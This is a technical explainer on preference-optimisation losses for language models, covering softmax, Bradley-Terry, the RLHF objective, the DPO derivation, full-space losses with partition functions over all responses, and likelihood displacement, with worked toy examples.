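# Approximating preference losses that compare a response with every possible alternative

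## How language models score responses and learn from preferences

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a language model that can already write fluent text learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A person or another model marks the better of two responses, and a training loss turns that judgement into a change in the model's probabilities. Most such losses involve only the two responses being compared. Others, called full-space losses, contrast the preferred response with every response the model could have written, so they contain a sum over all of them. For text of ordinary length, this sum has too many terms to add up one by one, so practical methods either eliminate it or estimate it from a sample of responses, and some break the comparison into smaller ones at each token.

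### Tokens, vocabulary and softmax

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which contains V tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) separates a benefit of a larger vocabulary from a drawback. The same text needs fewer tokens, but an untrained model, which spreads its probability about evenly, has to spread it over more possible tokens.

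Recent open models mostly have vocabularies of between 128,000 and 262,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's latest model family, gives 128K, and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 160K. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists 262K for every model in the family, including those meant for phones. Vocabularies have grown over the years, but they barely depend on model size. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 201,088 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 32,000 for Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. It lists 50,272 for Meta's older OPT family at both 125 million and 175 billion parameters.

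A published vocabulary size can refer to the number of tokens in a model's tokenizer or the slightly larger number of entries in its output layer. Qwen (2026) lists 248,320 output-layer entries for Qwen3.5 and marks the number as padded, meaning that it includes spare entries that round the layer up to a size convenient for the hardware. The later Qwen 3.6 has the same padded figure in its configuration, but *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports 248,044 tokens in that model's tokenizer files. The 276 spare entries make little difference to the theory but matter slightly in code that sums over the whole output layer.

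To choose the next token, the model starts from the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens of the response written so far. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, describe the computation in two parts. A neural network turns the prefix into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. A matrix with one row per token then turns the hidden embedding into V scores, the logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

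$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<k}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u=1}^{V} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the response before position $k$, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's trainable parameters. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four tokens: "Yes", "No", a full stop, and a marker that ends the response. The prompt is a yes-or-no question, and the tokens' logits at the first position are 3, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 24.17. Dividing by this sum gives "Yes" a probability of 0.83 and "No" a probability of 0.11. The sum has four terms here and about 262,000 in Gemma 4. Computers routinely calculate even the larger sum at every position.

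### The probability of a whole response

A response is a string of L tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prefix before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

The end marker counts as one of the L tokens. Without it, "Yes" could be either a complete response or the beginning of a longer one, and the formula would give both the same score.

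Suppose that in the toy model "Yes" has probability 0.83, the full stop after it has 0.5, and the end marker after that has 0.9. The product is 0.37. Code does the same sum in logarithms, where products become additions (all logarithms here are natural ones):

$$\log 0.83 + \log 0.5 + \log 0.9 = -0.19 - 0.69 - 0.11 \approx -0.98$$

and $e^{-0.98}$ is again about 0.37. For three tokens the logarithms are only a convenience. For a response of 1,000 tokens with the same average log-probability per token, the product would be around $10^{-143}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, while its logarithm is a harmless −328. For comparison, a model that has learned nothing and gives all of 128,000 tokens the same probability would score $-\log 128{,}000$, or −11.76, for each token, and so about −35.3 for the three-token response.

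The 1,000-token response is no worse than the short one, token for token. It has a tiny probability because it has a thousand factors, nearly all below 1. Where a loss needs to compare responses of different lengths, a common remedy is the length-normalised probability, which Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, define as

$$\bar\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/L}$$

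This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is the average log-probability per token. Both of the responses above score 0.72. Im and colleagues use this mean because responses often run to hundreds of tokens, so a ratio of raw probabilities can vary widely with a difference in length or small changes in each token's probability. The name is a bit misleading, since 0.72 is not the chance that the model writes either response.

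### Learning from examples and from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. It maximises the log-probability of the given response or, which is the same thing, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

The loss for the three-token response is 0.98. If training raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.83 to 0.92 and leaves the probabilities of the other two tokens in the response unchanged, the loss falls to 0.88. The extra probability comes from the alternatives to "Yes" at that position, because the softmax probabilities there add up to 1.

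This method needs somebody to supply good responses, and it gives no direct information about which responses are bad. People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an excellent one, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a practical reason to use preference data. Each item of preference data contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Usually the fine-tuned model writes both responses and human labellers choose between them. Many papers depart from this procedure, for example by using another AI model as the rater or by taking the responses from an existing dataset that a different model wrote.

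A preference is a choice and not a number, so training needs some assumption about how choices arise from quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also has a long history in ranking sports teams and chess players. It gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

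$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The model therefore allows for raters who disagree or make mistakes, and treats a mistake as less likely the further apart the two scores are.

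Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers have to estimate them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that came before DPO, does this with a second network, the reward model. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. This loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the choices people made.

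### Maximising reward without straying too far

Once there is a reward, the obvious next step is to train the language model, now in the role of the policy, to write responses that score highly. Doing only that tends to go wrong. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it saw in training, and a policy free to go anywhere can end up far from them, or can settle on one high-scoring answer and lose its variety. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

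$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

For each prompt, the first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy writes. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

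It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of drift.

RLHF approaches this objective by reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. But the objective also has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, derives it in small steps. Flip the sign and divide by $\beta$, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, this is the same as the average of

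$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log w(y), \qquad w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

That looks like a KL divergence between the policy and $w$. It would be one if $w$ were a probability distribution, but its values do not in general add up to 1. Dividing them by their total repairs this. The total is the partition function,

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

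and after the division the quantity to minimise is a true KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, which depends only on the reference model, the reward and $\beta$. So the minimum lies where the divergence is zero, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In other words, take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale. A case with only three possible responses and $\beta = 1$ shows the arithmetic:

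| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.79 | 1.00 |

The partition function $Z$ is 2.79. A policy that stays at the reference model gets an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty. Always answering C gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of $\log(1/0.2) = 1.61$, which leaves 0.39, less than the reference model's 0.70. The best policy gets an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03, equal to $\log Z$. The result is sensitive to $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$ the probability of C rises only from 0.20 to 0.23, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it rises above 0.999.

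$Z$ is easy to add up by hand for three responses, but for a real language model the sum runs over every possible response. There are far too many to list, and each term would need its own pass through the reference model and the reward model.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues used the exact solution to do without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on preference data by minimising

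$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over the dataset. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the reward of a response replaced by $\beta$ times the log of the policy's probability for it divided by the reference model's. That quantity is the implicit reward. The partition function is absent because it cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other. DPO is a pairwise loss: it compares the preferred response with a single negative, meaning a response that should score lower, and here the negative is the rejected response.

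The reference model is normally the fine-tuned model that generated the responses. When the preference data comes from elsewhere and that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so that it at least gives reasonable probabilities to similar text.

Lambert's four-line implementation of the loss takes the summed log-probabilities of the two responses under the two models, subtracts them from one another, multiplies the result by $\beta$ and applies the log of the logistic function. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for every pair.

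The toy model can serve as the reference. The preferred response is "Yes", a full stop and the end marker, with a log-probability of −0.98. The rejected response has "No" in place of "Yes" and the same probabilities after it, so its log-probability is −2.98. If training raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.92 and lowers that of "No" from 0.11 to 0.04, the policy's log-probabilities become −0.88 and −4.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.010 and −0.104, their difference is 0.114, and the loss is 0.638. The policy now produces the rejected response about a third as often as before, but the implied probability of the preference has risen only from 0.50 to 0.53.

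A small $\beta$ therefore allows the response probabilities to change a great deal. To bring the implied probability to 0.9 in this example, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22, which means changing the odds between the responses by a factor of 3.5 billion. That is extreme over three tokens, but over responses of 1,000 tokens it averages roughly 0.02 per token, which would be hard to notice at any single position.

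DPO uses whole-response log-probabilities, so response length directly affects the comparison. SimPO, a later variant, scores a response by $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. It also sets a target margin by which the preferred response should outscore the other. For each pair, the DPO loss depends on only four log-probabilities and the SimPO loss on only two. If the toy model moved probability between "Yes" followed immediately by the end marker and a long string of full stops, neither loss would change.

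## Write down the full loss and find what cannot be summed

Unlike the DPO and SimPO losses, a full-space loss has a term for every response. Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be a score that the model being trained gives to response $y$, and let $\tau$ be a positive number, the temperature. The loss for a preferred response $y_w$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -s_\theta(x,y_w) + \tau \log \sum_{y} e^{s_\theta(x,y)/\tau}$$

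where the sum runs over all possible responses, including $y_w$. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, use this loss in a method called Discriminative Fine-Tuning. Their score is the log-probability of the response, either as it stands or divided by the number of tokens.

The motivating example for the loss is a prompt that asks which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. The right and wrong answers share every token except the last. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answer raises the probability of its last token, but the wrong last token may keep a high probability. The sum in the full-space loss includes the wrong answer, so lowering that answer's score lowers the loss.

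### The gradient

Dividing each term of the sum by the total gives a probability distribution over responses:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_\theta(x,y)/\tau}}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y} e^{s_\theta(x,y)/\tau}$$

The loss is then $-\tau \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. Apart from the factor $\tau$, this is the usual loss for training a classifier with one class for every response the model could write. It is never negative, and it approaches zero only as $p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ approaches 1.

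The gradient of the first term is simply $-\nabla s_\theta(x,y_w)$. For the second term, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\, \tau \log Z_\theta(x) = \frac{\tau}{Z_\theta(x)} \sum_{y} e^{s_\theta(x,y)/\tau}\, \frac{\nabla s_\theta(x,y)}{\tau} = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla s_\theta(x,y)$$

and so

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\nabla s_\theta(x,y_w) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla s_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

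Gradient descent pushes the score of the preferred response up, and it pushes the score of every response, including the preferred one, down in proportion to that response's probability under $p_\theta$. The net push on the preferred response is up by $1 - p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, and the pushes down on all the other responses add up to the same amount.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) derives this gradient for energy-based models, a broad family in which a network gives each possible output an energy. The energy is a score with its sign reversed, so low energy means high probability. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same form for preference training.

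The responses in the second term come from $p_\theta$, which is usually not the policy. If the score is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, then $e^{s/\tau}$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}$, so $p_\theta$ is the policy with each response's probability raised to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaled to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts weight towards responses that are already likely, so most of the downward push falls on the most likely wrong answers. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss approaches the gap in log-probability between the policy's most likely response and the preferred one.

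### A model with four possible responses

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and every response is exactly two tokens long, so it needs no end marker. The first token is a with probability 0.8. The second is a or b with equal probability, whatever came first. The preferred response is aa, and each response's score is its log-probability.

| Response | Probability | Probability squared | $p_\theta$ at $\tau = 0.5$ | Derivative of the loss with respect to the score |
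|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa (preferred) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.471 | −0.529 |
| ab | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.471 | +0.471 |
| ba | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.029 | +0.029 |
| bb | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.029 | +0.029 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.000 | 0 |

At $\tau = 0.5$ the exponent $1/\tau$ is 2, so the sum is 0.34 and the loss is

$$-\log 0.4 + 0.5 \log 0.34 = 0.916 - 0.539 = 0.377$$

At $\tau = 1$ the sum is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the loss is 0.916. The smaller loss at $\tau = 0.5$ does not mean a better fit, since the model is the same in both cases.

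A real training step changes logits, and one logit affects many responses at once. The derivative of a response's log-probability with respect to a token's logit is 1 minus the token's probability if the response has that token at that position, and the negative of the token's probability if it has another. At $\tau = 1$, the loss's derivative is therefore −0.2 for the logit of the first a and −0.5 for that of the second. At $\tau = 0.5$, the derivative for the second a is still −0.5, but the one for the first a shrinks to −0.059. The first token is a in 94% of responses under $p_\theta$, compared with 80% under the policy, and the resulting downward push on its logit cancels most of the upward push.

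The lower temperature therefore concentrates nearly all the training effort on the position where aa differs from its main rival, ab. The arithmetic question needs the same concentration because its right and wrong answers differ only at the end.

### Counting the terms

The sum has four terms here. In general, a response of L tokens has V choices at each position, so there are $V^L$ possible responses. A vocabulary size of V = 128,256 is near the lower end of the range for recent open models, and L = 100 is about a short paragraph. With these values, there are about $10^{511}$ possible responses, since $\log_{10}(128{,}256) \approx 5.108$.

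The exact rules for what counts as a response make little difference. If the end marker must be the hundredth token and cannot appear earlier, there are $128{,}255^{99}$ possible responses, or about $10^{506}$. Including all the shorter responses raises this by less than one part in 100,000. The same difficulty arises with smaller models. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) reports a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and generations of 40 tokens, which give about $10^{188}$ terms.

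One run of the network gives the probabilities of all V possible next tokens, so an exhaustive sum needs one run for each prefix rather than one for each response. That is about 128,000 runs per prompt for two-token responses, which is slow but possible, and about 16 billion for three-token responses. Training would also have to repeat the calculation after every update, because the scores change.

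Most of the strings are gibberish with tiny probabilities, but even without them the sum has too many terms to compute. With only two plausible tokens at each of 100 positions, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, plausible responses.

Researchers met this obstacle before current language models existed. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), Edunov, Ott and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models with several losses defined over all possible outputs, including one with a length-normalised score and a temperature of 1. They replaced the full set of outputs with candidates that the model generated, generally 16 per training example.

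The missing terms can affect training. When Edunov and colleagues added the human reference translation to the candidates, training could become unstable because the model learned to give low probabilities to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly more likely than the rest. The probability taken from the candidates could go to outputs outside the set, which the truncated sum did not penalize.

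### Four sums that look alike

Papers on preference training contain several sums over responses or tokens, often with similar symbols, and confusing them leads to mistakes about which ones a method may ignore. The four-response model shows how they differ. Suppose training raises the probability that the second token is a, given that the first is a, from 0.5 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The responses aa and ab then have probabilities 0.64 and 0.16.

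| Sum | Terms | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition function of the reward-tilted target | $V^L$ | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Partition function of the trained scores, $\tau = 0.5$ | $V^L$ | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Sequence-level KL divergence from the reference | $V^L$ | 0 | 0.15 |
| Next-token softmax denominator after a first a | V | 2 | 5 |

The reward-tilted target is the best policy for the RLHF objective, and its partition function is $Z(x)$. For the table, the reference is the untrained model, $\beta$ is 1, and the reward is 1 for aa and 0 for the rest, so $Z(x) = 0.4e + 0.6 \approx 1.69$. Training does not change $Z(x)$, so the derivation of the best policy could ignore it.

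The partition function of the trained scores, $Z_\theta(x)$, does change during training, and its gradient provides all the downward pressure on the scores. Chen and colleagues use both partition functions in one paper and distinguish them only by the subscript $\theta$. Deleting $\log Z_\theta(x)$ as a constant would leave only $-s_\theta(x,y_w)$. If the score were an unrestricted number, such as the output of a reward network, training could then lower this loss forever by raising all scores together.

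In the example, $Z_\theta$ rises from 0.34 to 0.46 even though the model has improved. The full loss still falls, from 0.377 to 0.053, because the log-probability of aa rises by more than the second term does.

The sequence-level KL divergence, the penalty in the RLHF objective, is also a sum over all responses. It depends on the trained weights but does not normalise anything. It is an average over responses from the policy, so one can estimate it by sampling responses and averaging their log-ratios. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that this estimate is right on average but often varies widely and can be negative, although the true divergence cannot. In the example, the true value is 0.15, but a single sample gives 0.47 if the policy writes aa, −0.92 if it writes ab, and 0 otherwise.

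Amini and colleagues reduce the variation by computing the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions exactly at each sampled prefix. This divergence is 0.19 after a first a, and zero after a first b and at the start of the response. A single sample therefore gives an estimate of 0.19 or 0, which still averages 0.15 and is never negative. The full-space loss is harder to estimate because it takes the logarithm of a sum. Even if an estimate of $Z_\theta$ is right on average, its logarithm generally is not.

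The last row of the table is the denominator of the softmax at a single prefix. If the prefix is a and the logits of a and b as the next token are both 0, the denominator is $1 + 1 = 2$. Raising the logit of a to 1.39 increases the denominator to $4 + 1 = 5$ and the probability of a to 0.8. The sum has only V terms, so it is routine to compute, although it takes memory and time.

### When the full sum is easy

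The full sum has a structure that sometimes makes it easy. Let the score be the log-probability, and let $F(h)$ be the sum over all ways of completing prefix $h$, with the probability of each completion raised to the power $1/\tau$. For a finished response, $F$ is 1. For any other prefix,

$$F(h) = \sum_{v=1}^{V} \pi_\theta(v \mid h)^{1/\tau}\, F(hv)$$

where $hv$ is the prefix with token $v$ added. The full sum $Z_\theta(x)$ is the value of $F$ at the prompt. In the four-response model with $\tau = 0.5$, $F$ is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ after either first token, and the full sum is $0.64 \times 0.5 + 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.34$, as before.

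At $\tau = 1$ the exponent disappears. Before the last token, $F$ is the sum of the next-token probabilities, which is 1. One position earlier, each next-token probability is multiplied by 1, so the sum is again 1, and so on back to the prompt. In the words of *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019), local normalisation implies overall normalisation. The full sum is therefore exactly 1 for any number of responses, as long as the model always finishes its response.

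The full-space loss at $\tau = 1$ is then $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The push down has no net effect on the weights:

$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{y} \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

This qualifies the argument that Guo and colleagues give for their loss. They write that supervised fine-tuning has only "one-sided optimization power", and they present the second term as the penalty on bad answers. When the score is the plain log-probability and $\tau = 1$, that term is always zero. Supervised fine-tuning already lowers the total probability of the alternatives when it raises that of the chosen response, because probabilities sum to one. With this score, the loss differs from supervised fine-tuning only at other temperatures, which change how strongly it pushes down each alternative.

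Dividing the log-probability by the length also breaks the identity. In the four-response model, the length-normalised probabilities are the square roots of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.90. The sum grows quickly with length. If a model gives every token a probability of $1/V$, each of the $V^L$ strings has a length-normalised probability of $1/V$, so the total is $V^{L-1}$. For V = 128,256 and L = 100, that is about $10^{506}$, whereas the ordinary probabilities of the same strings add up to 1.

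### Merging prefixes

The sum is also manageable at other temperatures if the model conditions on few enough previous tokens. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) defines an n-gram model as one in which the probability of the next token depends only on the previous $n-1$ tokens. When $n = 2$, all prefixes of the same length that end in the same token have the same possible futures with the same probabilities, and so the same value of $F$. There are then only $V$ values at each position, instead of a separate one for every prefix.

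Dynamic programming takes advantage of this by computing each shared value once and reusing it. At each position it computes V values, each from a sum of V terms, so it needs about $L V^2$ multiplications and additions in total. For V = 128,256 and L = 100, that is about $1.6 \times 10^{12}$, which one modern graphics processor can easily handle. Dai and Du describe an equivalent procedure, the forward algorithm, for models that label the items of a sequence and score only neighbouring pairs of labels.

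Each additional previous token that the model conditions on multiplies the number of operations by V. A model that conditions on the previous two tokens needs about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and one that conditions on the previous three needs about $3 \times 10^{22}$.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines the hidden state of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, as a function of everything read so far. Two prefixes that end in the same fifty tokens can therefore have different next-token probabilities because of a word near the beginning. Their values of $F$ then differ as well, so a program has to follow each prefix separately to compute the exact sum. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes a transformer, like an n-gram model, as having finite memory, but the memory is so long that exact dynamic programming is intractable.

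Amini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the KL divergence. It can be computed exactly and efficiently for some models with a fixed, finite set of internal states, if each token leads from one state to exactly one next state. Without that condition, the exact calculation is hard in general, and they do not expect an efficient method for transformers.

### Sampling from the distribution in the gradient

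One might hope to avoid the sum by sampling. The gradient needs only an average over responses from $p_\theta$, and a language model is good at producing samples. But its samples come from $\pi_\theta$. To draw a response from $p_\theta$ one token at a time, a program would have to choose each token with probability

$$p_\theta(v \mid h) = \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid h)^{1/\tau}\, F(hv)}{F(h)}$$

which contains the same sums over completions. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) and *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) both run into this difficulty. They study $p_\theta$ with temperatures below 1 as a way to get better answers from a model without training it.

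The temperature setting in most text-generation software solves the problem only in special cases. It raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales at every position, so it leaves out the factors of $F$. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that this gives the right distribution only if the product of the rescaling factors is the same for every response. The four-response model happens to meet this condition. Its factors are 0.68 at the first position and 0.5 at the second, whichever token came first, so their product is always 0.34.

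A small change to the model breaks the condition. Suppose the second token is always a when the first is b, so the possible responses are aa, ab and ba, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. At $\tau = 0.5$ the full sum is $0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36$, and $p_\theta$ gives ba a probability of about 0.11. Token-by-token sampling at the same temperature gives it $0.04/0.68$, or about 0.06, which is roughly half as much.

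*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains the direction of the error. Compared with token-by-token sampling, $p_\theta$ favours a token that leads to a few likely completions over one that leads to many unlikely ones. In the example, b has one certain completion, while a splits its probability between two.

The same work samples approximately from $p_\theta$ with a Metropolis–Hastings method, which repeatedly proposes changes to a response and accepts or rejects them using the model's probabilities. According to *Scalable Power Sampling*, this took about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Training would require this extra computation whenever an update needed new samples.

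## Cancel the sum by comparing two responses

DPO needs neither the sum over all responses nor samples from the model, because the partition function cancels. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the best policy for the RLHF objective, $\pi^*$. Let $\rho^*(y)$ be that policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. The formula for the best policy makes this ratio equal to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

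$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term depends on the prompt but not on the response. For two responses to the same prompt it therefore disappears:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \rho^*(y_w) - \beta \log \rho^*(y_l)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and taking the negative log of the preference probability gives the DPO loss.

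In the earlier example with three responses, the rewards of A, B and C were 0, 1 and 2, and $\log Z$ was 1.03. Their implicit rewards under the best policy are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the true reward, but the differences between them are the same as the differences between the true rewards.

The cancellation requires both responses to answer the same prompt, because different prompts have different partition functions. The reference model must also give both responses a positive probability. Preferences must depend on rewards only through their difference, which rules out raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues also works for rankings of several responses under the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry. Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$ is useful only if the model can represent the best policy and the data contain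 enough comparisons to find it.

### What one pair leaves open

The subtraction is exact and needs no sampling, but it removes any information about the level that the two responses share. This is harmless for rewards, since adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. But it matters for a policy, because multiplying the probabilities of two responses by the same factor changes how often the model writes them.

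Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and the rejected response a probability of 0.1 each, and $\beta$ is 0.1:

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| First trained policy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.659 |
| Second trained policy | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.659 |

Both trained policies make the preferred response twice as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. The first generates the preferred response twice as often as the reference model does. The second generates it a fifth as often as the reference model, and 97% of its output is responses that nobody rated.

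This is underdetermination: policies that behave very differently have the same loss, so the data and the loss together do not determine which one training should produce. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe it as one constraint on two unknown probabilities. In their example the loss requires the preferred response to be 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints the last number as 0.0002, which would give a ratio of 5.)

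Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove an extreme version of this. They assume that each response occurs in only one pair and has its own parameter. The loss then approaches zero as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's grows. A model can increase this ratio without limit by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, as long as the preferred response's probability stays above zero. The optimal policies therefore include some that put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the data. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but does not rule it out. Real models share parameters between responses, but Fisch and colleagues argue that models with billions of parameters, trained on a few labels per pair, come closer to their assumption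 than one might expect.

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective was supposed to prevent this kind of drift, and the derivation of DPO begins with it. But *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) derives the same loss from a weaker objective, which applies the penalty only to the responses in the dataset. Let $t$ be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Each rated response then contributes $t \log t$ to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. This term is zero at $t = 1$ but lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some unrated response has at least as high a reward as a rated one, moving probability to it from the rated one can therefore reduce the penalty without lowering the expected reward. As a result, the optimum of the weaker objective gives any such rated response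 at most 37% of its reference probability. The proof shows that both objectives lead to the same loss, but not that DPO training reaches this optimum.

### Likelihood displacement

Experiments are needed to determine whether preferred responses lose probability in practice. Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

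Their simplest test used prompts containing a statement, to which the model replied with a single token saying whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The probabilities below are averages over ten such runs, before training and at the largest fall:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained include |
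|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

When "Yes" was preferred over "No", other spellings of "yes" gained probability, which is harmless. When the two tokens had similar meanings, much of the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

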